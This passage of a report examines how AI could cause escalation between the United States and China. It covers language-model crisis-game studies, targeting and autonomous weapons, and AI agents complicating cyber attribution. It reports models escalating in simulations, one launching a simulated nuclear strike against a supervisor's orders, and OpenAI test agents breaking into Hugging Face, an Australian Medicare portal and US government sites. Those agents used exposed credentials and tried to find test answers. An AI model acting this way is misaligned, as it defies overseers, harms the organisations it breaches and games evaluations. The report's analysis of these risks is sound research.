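Targeting software could contribute to escalation between the United States and China even when it identifies a target correctly. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and software that recognises the launcher may not be able to tell which is on it. American commanders might destroy several launchers to protect their ships, and Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States had begun to eliminate their nuclear forces, which would be inadvertent escalation. If AI helped American forces find and hit launchers faster, they would destroy more of them before either government recognised the misunderstanding.

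Language models could advise military decision-makers, summarising reports and drafting options in seconds. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers this use more likely than giving models authority to act, and safer because people oversee it. But it warns that officials with too much information to absorb may come to approve a model's proposals with little thought, in effect leaving the decision to the model. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that a model may misjudge an adversary's intent or recommend coercion with unwarranted confidence.

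Faster advice could also give leaders more time to think. Suppose a leader has 30 minutes to respond to a warning, and staff analysis takes 20. If AI cuts the analysis to five minutes, the leader has 25 minutes to deliberate instead of 10. But if AI also lets the rival strike in 15 minutes instead of 30, the leader is back to 10. The two sides may then face a security dilemma over time instead of weapons, in which each adopts AI to gain time but loses it again because the other can strike faster.

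Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a further human decision. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems. Such weapons can make a country's intentions harder to read. When a crewed warship fires a warning shot, the other side can usually assume that an officer meant to send a message, but if an autonomous boat fires it, the other side has to consider whether the software malfunctioned. It may dismiss a deliberate warning as a fault, or mistake a fault for a deliberate attack.

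### When machines respond to machines

Financial markets show what can happen when automated systems react to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, as trading programs responded to one another's sales. An automatic five-second halt in an important futures market helped to stop the fall, and the index soon recovered most of the loss. Some writers on military AI fear that a "flash war" could begin in a similar way, but two navies have no equivalent of that automatic halt to suspend the fighting.

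Suppose two fleets of drones near Taiwan each have instructions to answer any attack with 20 percent more force than it used. The tenth response would be about six times as large as the first attack. If each response took a day, the two governments would have more than a week to intervene. If each took ten seconds, the fighting would reach the same level in under two minutes, without anyone having decided to fight a battle of that size.

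Programmers could limit this by capping automatic responses or requiring a person to approve any attack above a certain size. But a commander may fear that drones that wait for approval will lose to drones that don't. As in the stag hunt, both sides could prefer to keep the pause for approval and still drop it because neither trusts the other to wait. No two major powers have fought each other with forces like these, so the idea of a flash war is extrapolated mainly from financial markets. The comparison is imperfect because markets have many participants who trade all day, whereas opposing drone fleets might not meet until a crisis had already begun.

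### Crisis games played by language models

The evidence on AI advice is more direct, because researchers can put models in the position of leaders and record what they choose. Rivera and colleagues invented eight countries and had one language model play all of them in each game. Over 14 simulated days, the model could choose from 27 kinds of action for each country, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

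The researchers gave each action a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly during the simulation. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. The models also tended to build up their countries' forces. In some games, the score jumped by more than half in a day, and the researchers could not predict these jumps. However, most of the increases between the beginning and end of the simulation were not statistically significant.

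Nuclear strikes were rare for most of the models. In the neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2 percent of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none. They made up about 7 percent of the actions chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its justification for one strike included the words "We have it! Let's use it." A sensible government would not choose such a model as an adviser, but Rivera and colleagues point out that users can sometimes undo a model's safety training.

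These models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a test of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Models that reasoned for longer before answering were no safer, and in some runs, a model launched a simulated nuclear strike against a supervisor's orders.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that the alarm is premature. They repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten simulations for each change they tested. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider de-escalation before acting reduced the model's average escalation score from 6.4 to 2.8 and eliminated the few nuclear strikes. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from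 1 to 0.01 cut the score by 48 percent.

The results show that users can influence the advice of at least one model. But a user can presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily, and an officer under pressure to find military options might do so unintentionally. A lower escalation score also doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of war, since restraint by one side may embolden the other.

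### Nuclear crises with newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed.

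At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender. When a model threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Three all-out nuclear wars occurred. Gemini chose one, and simulated accidents caused the other two by turning GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into full-scale attacks.

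GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it usually went no further than nuclear posturing, and it lost every time it faced another model. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and typically went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Its opponents did not expect this. With one turn left in a game that Claude was winning, Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

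Human leaders make the same mistake when they assume that a rival who held back before will do so again. The result also means that a government could test a model on slow-moving crises, find it cautious, and then get very different advice when time is short. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

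Payne's games probably exaggerate the danger. They had winners and losers, and a model that was losing at the deadline had nothing to gain from restraint. Some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile described a taste for risk. The games also had no human players for comparison, and people who knew the war was imaginary might have used nuclear weapons freely too.

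*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method and collected far more answers, about 380,000 from eight American and Chinese models. The researchers, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 76 short crisis scenarios and 75 scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each crisis, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

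The models recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time and nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's study. These two figures measure different things, because a game of about 16 turns gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, and its opponent may have used one already. A single question leaves out that build-up, even though many real crises develop over days.

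Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the options. The models often changed their answers to the same crisis:

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
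| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Two officers could ask DeepSeek the same question and get opposite advice. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

The advice also depended on which country was asking. Across all eight models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policies, such as Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack. Wording also affected some models' answers. When the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's and GLM's each rose by about 4.

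A CSIS commentary by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, written before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, singled out Chinese models, especially DeepSeek, as prone to escalation. They reported that DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time in a follow-up to CSIS's Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. But in the original benchmark, which did not cover nuclear decisions, the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the escalatory option about as often as the Chinese model Qwen2, which did so almost 45 percent of the time. DeepSeek came next.

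The paper that Jensen, Atalan and five colleagues published in August 2026 doesn't support those claims. DeepSeek recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, and all eight models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99 percent of their answers. The commentary mentions seven models and the paper eight, so the figures may come from different rounds of testing. The Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek did recommend nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, had the lowest overall share of nuclear answers, and the paper does not attribute the differences to the developers' nationality. DeepSeek's main problem seems to be inconsistency, since 78 percent of its nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer.

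Both 2026 studies used models that their developers have since replaced with more capable ones. More capable models might give more consistent advice, but the test of 12 models gives little reason to assume that their advice would be more restrained.

### Games with human players

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University developed a US–China game that researchers have used to compare people with language models. The game is set in 2026, when small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the US president on how to respond and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the weapon misfires and kills or injures members of the Chinese crews.

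*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated 80 games in each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon select targets. But all three models were also more likely to order American forces to hold fire unless fired upon.

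The briefing included the president's priorities: protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to GPT-3.5's instructions, it became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. A commander who told such a model to avoid escalation might therefore get worse advice than one who gave it no priorities.

The models were also poor at representing different kinds of people. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the results, and the simulated advisers almost never disagreed. This casts doubt on Kreps's hope that leaders could use AI to predict how a rival would interpret their actions. Newer models may do better, but a government would need evidence of that before relying on one to predict how Xi or Trump would react.

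Even after a de-escalatory first move, the human experts had a 65 percent chance of acting aggressively in the second, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

George Mason University ran a game in December 2023 using a modified version of the Hoover scenario and got a very different result. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how two councils separately advised the US president. One consisted of nine people, and GPT-4 played all nine members of the other. Staff of the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each council in turn.

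The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down near Taiwan and Chinese vessels surrounded it. Over three turns of about 40 minutes each, China threatened trade routes, jammed communications and moved troops close to Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan controls near the Chinese coast. The human council authorised lethal force if necessary to reach the destroyer. It later ordered heavy sanctions, escorts for merchant ships and a cyber operation against Chinese jamming. It also warned that any attack on American forces, including satellites, would be an act of war. The AI council recommended diplomacy, stronger defences and limited sanctions.

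The Chinese team backed down when it faced the human council. When it faced the AI council, it seized Kinmen and Matsu and kept up a blockade to prepare for invading Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones call this a decision to invade, though the game ended before any landing on the main island. They think the AI council's caution made the Chinese team bolder.

The game shows how cautious advice could lead the other side to miscalculate. The Chinese players took the AI council's preference for de-escalation as a sign that the United States was not committed to defending Taiwan. Rivera and colleagues' scores and many later tests measure only how often a model escalates, but the game suggests that a rival's response matters too.

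One game cannot show that assertiveness works better or that AI councils are too timid. Another Chinese team might have attacked the human council or spared the AI one. The staff playing China were Americans guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. They were also not fully separated from the human council and its conversations, so they knew more about its thinking than Beijing would. GPT-4 is also not always the more cautious player, since Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated discussion among advisers made its choices more aggressive.

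The human council's strong warnings succeeded, but it had privately decided not to use force to defend Kinmen and Matsu. If the Chinese team had seized the islands anyway, the Americans would have had to accept the loss or fight for territory they thought they could not defend. The game ended after the third turn, so the players never found out what would have happened if the warnings had failed.

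### The case that leaders will be careful

Some people expect AI to make leaders more cautious. Leaders have a reason not to start a war that depends on AI if they don't know whether their own systems will work or what a rival's can do. The record of restraint that Lin-Greenberg describes supports this view. Uncrewed weapons may also make restraint easier, because destroying one kills nobody. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later.

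Uncertainty may not always make people careful. In the Hoover game, Lamparth and colleagues randomly told some teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well its crew was trained. Neither significantly changed what the experts recommended. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it found no sign that people were much more careful with an unreliable weapon.

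Uncertainty can also lead to precautions that look threatening. If Chinese leaders feared that AI would help the United States find their mobile missiles, they might move them, put them on higher alert or give local commanders more authority to fire. These steps would be meant to protect China's ability to retaliate, but American intelligence analysts could mistake them for preparations to attack.

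Another reassuring argument is that no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of such decisions. The United States and China both said so in 2024 and discussed human control of AI again in 2026. Leaders also have a strong interest in keeping this power for themselves.

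Governments have nevertheless automated parts of the process. In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to give the final command. Payne cites experimental research suggesting that automation may also make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government that feared a surprise attack might find that added credibility attractive.

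Governments seem unlikely to hand nuclear launch decisions entirely to AI, but a person who gives the final order can still be misled by a false warning or a skewed list of options. Petrov's judgment was useful because he had a reason to doubt the satellites and another system to check them against. A leader who receives a single AI-generated assessment minutes before a decision may have no reason to doubt it and no other way to check it.

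### What simulated choices reveal about real advice

Governments would usually add classified information, their own doctrine and detailed instructions to a developer's model before using it. Jensen and colleagues say that a model adapted in this way may behave differently and needs its own tests. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear threat.

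The format of a test also affects the answers. When the researchers reran a small sample of the crises with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the scenarios, models that rejected the listed options mostly combined them or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Real advisers can propose such responses, but multiple-choice tests usually don't allow them.

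These studies are more useful for finding ways advice can go wrong. A leader who sees one well-written recommendation cannot tell whether the same model would have advised the opposite on another try. Staff could ask the model the same question many times and report how much the answers varied. They could also test whether its advice changes when it is given a deadline or when the briefing calls the danger existential. These checks take time, so staff would have to do most of them before a crisis.

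None of these experiments measured how much AI advice changes what officials decide, and Jensen and colleagues recommend studying this next. In the George Mason game, which provides a little evidence on this question, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human council had not considered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had offered them during the game. Nobody suggested threatening nuclear war to the players, and they might have been much more sceptical of that idea.

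## When an AI accident or a third party's attack looks like a state's act

In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, partly because some of the traffic had passed through the United Arab Emirates. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had coached them.

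A government that blames the wrong attacker may retaliate against a country that has done nothing, and that country will see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack. AI agents make this mistake more likely because they can carry out a skilled intrusion for a small group of amateurs, or without anyone ordering it.

### How investigators identify an attacker

Attribution means working out who is responsible for a cyberattack. Security specialists try to find out which computers the attack came from, who was using them, and whether a government ordered it.

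Hackers reuse code and have habits, so their tools can link one intrusion to another. In 2014 the security company FireEye reported that one group had compiled most of its malicious software during working hours in Moscow. Servers and accounts may lead to the person who paid for them. Investigators also ask who would have wanted the stolen data or the damage.

Attackers can forge some of these clues. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that imitated North Korean code. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

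Identifying who is responsible for an attack often takes longer than a crisis would allow. The FBI took less than four weeks to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The American and British governments took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017. Governments may identify the attacker before they announce it, but they may also have to decide how to respond before they know who it was.

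Autonomous agents make each of these clues less reliable. An agent can write new code for every target and work at any hour, and thousands of unrelated people may use the same model. Skill is also becoming weaker evidence that a state is responsible. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks can achieve, and that AI will ease it. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, amateurs can now attempt attacks that used to require specialists.

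The same RAND researchers saw one AI model take advantage of another's progress in breaking into a system. If this happens outside a test, investigators may find traces of two intruders and blame one for what the other did.

Motive may be the most misleading clue. A person who breaks into a ministry's network usually wants to steal secrets or cause harm, but an AI agent may break in because it is looking for a statistic the ministry holds. Investigators therefore have to ask both who was behind the attack and whether anyone intended it.

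### How a sound rule becomes unreliable

Suppose officials think there is a 0.7 chance that a rival state is behind an intrusion. They then learn that the intruder was highly skilled. If a state was responsible, the chance of seeing that much skill is 0.5. If anyone else was responsible, it is only 0.05. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the state is guilty:

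0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.35 / 0.365 = 0.96

The officials can be 96 percent sure. Now suppose AI agents become common, and the chance of seeing the same skill from anyone else rises to 0.4:

0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.47 = 0.74

The same evidence now justifies only 74 percent confidence. Officials who still treat a skilled intrusion as near-proof of state guilt will be wrong in about 26 cases out of 100, rather than the four they expect. If they retaliate only when they are at least 90 percent sure, a skilled intrusion is no longer enough evidence once the chance that anyone else's intrusion would show such skill passes about 0.13.

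The change also makes the officials' earlier beliefs matter more:

| Belief in state guilt before the evidence | Afterwards, if skill is rare outside states (0.05) | Afterwards, if agents make it common (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 92% |
| 70% | 96% | 74% |
| 40% | 87% | 45% |

When skill was rare, a suspicious official and a relaxed one drew fairly similar conclusions from the same evidence. Once skill is common, they may be 47 percentage points apart, and the decision depends largely on what each already thought of the rival. Jervis found that people fit ambiguous evidence to their existing beliefs, which is especially worrying here because AI agents make the evidence more ambiguous.

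These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The initial belief should also fall as accidents and amateur attacks become more common, so officials who keep it at 0.7 may be making two mistakes.

### Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and digital keys its services use). The company said it had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and had reported the attack to law enforcement.

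Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would normally take days. The analysis showed what the agents had done but not whose they were. They mostly ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing, and they were trying to find answers to the test. But Hugging Face thought the attacker was using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses implied that somebody was deliberately attacking the company.

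OpenAI did not know this either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened from a presentation by the company. On 16 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it. Four days later it contacted Hugging Face again, because an investigation into a break-in on its own systems had found Hugging Face credentials that needed cancelling. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible.

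If someone had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, it could honestly have said no. Likewise, when a government asks its rival for an explanation, a sincere denial may still be false.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it acknowledged that one of its teams had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such warnings.

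OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. He had good reason to accept the explanation, because the two companies had worked on the problem together and neither would gain from a fight.

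### The Australian Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review its earlier tests. It found that on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved public and non-public data and read parts of the site's internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

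Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used documents released in the Australian parliament to trace how the news reached the government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness it described. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

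| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim discovered the breach | By 16 July | After OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was using about 7,000 graphics processors to search 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

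The scale of that search shows how much attribution can depend on a developer's own records. Services Australia could eventually confirm that its website had a weakness, but it learned from OpenAI who had exploited it. If the same agent had run on an open-weight model on someone's private computers, there might have been no company to email the agency.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitors agents in real time during testing and had alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than the nearly twelve weeks it took in the Medicare case, but two days could still be too long during a military crisis.

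### American government websites

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in ways the company had not intended. They copied public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. One agent found login details left exposed online and used them to get data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the data was neither classified nor sensitive.

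Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found an attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of damage. In CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, and that its agents often visited government websites because the sites were authoritative sources. Such visits make motive harder to infer, because an intelligence officer who saw unknown software visit one federal agency after another could reasonably suspect espionage.

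Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Transluce also found suspicious activity on websites associated with the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could not establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. These visits may have been equally harmless, but their source remained uncertain even though the main suspect was an American company co-operating with the investigation.

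### Hackers who use an agent as a tool

In a different kind of case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations around the world. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

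Nobody had chosen the target at Hugging Face, but a victim might have found it hard to tell the two cases apart. In both, software did most of the work faster than any human team could, and the model came from an American company. A model's country of origin is therefore poor evidence of the attacker's nationality, since a Chinese agency can use an American model and an American criminal can download a Chinese one.

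Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and the instructions they gave, which most victims can't. But some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for others to check its conclusion. A government might have the same problem if it had to persuade allies, or its rival, that an attack was deliberate.

### If the accident crossed between rivals

The known victims of the OpenAI agents described here were American or Australian. A similar accident involving a Chinese ministry would be much harder to explain. Chinese investigators might find a skilled intruder and trace it to an American company with US Defense Department contracts. If OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to tell them about the intrusion, as it did with Services Australia, they might suspect that it had needed the time to invent a story.

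If an escaped AI agent causes an intrusion, the American company's truthful statement that it was an accident could end the dispute or make little difference, depending on how independent of Washington Chinese officials already believe the company to be. Suppose the officials are 74 percent sure that Washington ordered the intrusion, and that the only other possibility is an escaped agent. They think there is an 80 percent chance that the company would admit to a real accident, and a 40 percent chance that it would claim one to cover up a government operation. By Bayes' rule, the company's statement lowers their confidence in American guilt only to 59 percent. If they put the chance of a cover-up at 5 percent, their confidence would fall to 15 percent.

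Chinese specialists have described this danger too. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like intentional escalation when the major powers already distrust each other. In another essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, she added that a malfunction could look like a coordinated attack, and that the speed of AI leaves less time to find out which it is. She was arguing for more co-operation with the United States, and she gave no example of such a mistake.

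The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September could carry an early warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even then, a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that the company responsible has not noticed.

### The Los Angeles exercise

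RAND has tested how American officials might respond to an attack by unknown AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants across the four runs played senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Seventeen participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

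The scenario began after a cyberattack had taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible when the participants discussed what the president should do. The scenario then moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. By then, the agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

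The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would discourage or forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they blamed rogue agents, they thought the United States would need China's help quickly to secure networks and stop the agents from spreading.

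They recognised that these responses were incompatible. A government that moved forces towards Taiwan in the first week would have trouble asking Beijing for help in the second. At 74 percent confidence, about one in four such moves would target a country that had not attacked and whose help might be essential.

Participants also thought waiting seemed dangerous. In every run, they worried about further attacks and said that this uncertainty would make them favour more aggressive action. They wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. An innocent China could easily mistake such measures for preparations to attack, particularly if it was dealing with the same rogue agents.

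Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The participants suggested strengthening defences for military communications and vital infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would allow time to investigate without accusing anyone. But the participants doubted that the government could shut down the right systems quickly, because private companies own most of them.

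The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what they would do. Each run lasted two hours, and nobody played the Chinese government, so participants did not see how Beijing might react to an accusation. The organisers gave them the correct answer after a week. Real officials might still be arguing about it months later and have to act on several incompatible theories at once.

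### Why the real incidents caused no crisis

None of the 2026 incidents caused a crisis between states, most obviously because they did little harm. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low impact, and nobody died in any of the cases. The victims were also in the developer's own country or in a close ally of the United States. When Australian officials learned of the breach, they also learned that OpenAI was responsible and was offering to help. They were angry about the delay but had no reason to think that Washington had attacked them.

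The history of deliberate cyberattacks is more reassuring, because it includes rivals. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of about 22 million people from the government's personnel office. American officials blamed China, but the United States did not respond with force. Since 2023 American officials have also accused Chinese hackers of preparing to disrupt American power, water and transport systems in a future war. If governments can tolerate intrusions they believe a rival ordered, they can probably tolerate most accidents, even when they blame the wrong country.

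That tolerance has mostly applied to spying and to preparations for attacks, not to attacks that kill people. An agent that shut down a hospital or entered a network used to control nuclear weapons would put much more pressure on leaders to respond. So would a minor intrusion into a military network while Chinese and American ships were confronting each other near Taiwan. In 1998 American officials had time to discover that the intruders were teenagers, and the country they suspected was much weaker and could not have answered a mistaken attack with nuclear weapons.

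Governments could also make the opposite mistake and excuse a real attack. In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. They claimed to support Islamic State, but investigators later linked the attack to Russian military intelligence. A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI programme could blame an escaped AI agent. As real accidents become more common, this excuse will become more believable, and an honest government will find it harder to prove that its own accident was real.

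## What one country's controls can and cannot contain

Suppose the United States and China each have a 2 percent chance every year of causing an AI disaster that harms both, and the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one such disaster is then 3.96 percent a year (1 − 0.98 × 0.98). If the United States made its own AI perfectly safe, both countries would still face a 2 percent annual risk from China.

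| | American risk | Chinese risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 2% | 2% | 3.96% |
| The United States becomes perfectly safe | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Both halve their risk | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| The United States halves its risk, but China hurries | 1% | 3.5% | 4.47% |

Over ten years, the joint risk would be 33 percent if neither country acted and 18 percent if one became perfectly safe. One country can therefore reduce the risk a lot on its own, but not below the level that the other creates. Moderate efforts by both countries can also reduce the risk as much as a perfect effort by one.

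The 2 percent figure is invented, and the two risks are probably not independent, because laboratories in both countries use similar methods and may share undiscovered flaws. The last row of the table matters more for policy because it shows that a measure that makes one country safer can leave both worse off if it makes the other rush.

### Dykes and weakest links

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, whoever provides it. Usually the contributions add up, as when several countries cut pollution. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other kinds. The smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets of a weakest-link good, and the largest determines how much everyone gets of a best-shot good.

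His example of a weakest link was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone, so building any dyke higher than the lowest one wastes money.

In a simple version with two islanders, each gives up 1 unit to build and gets 2 back only if both build. Each therefore gains 1 if both build, and an islander who builds alone loses 1. Building makes sense for an islander who thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to build. As in a stag hunt, the main obstacle is distrust, because neither can benefit without building.

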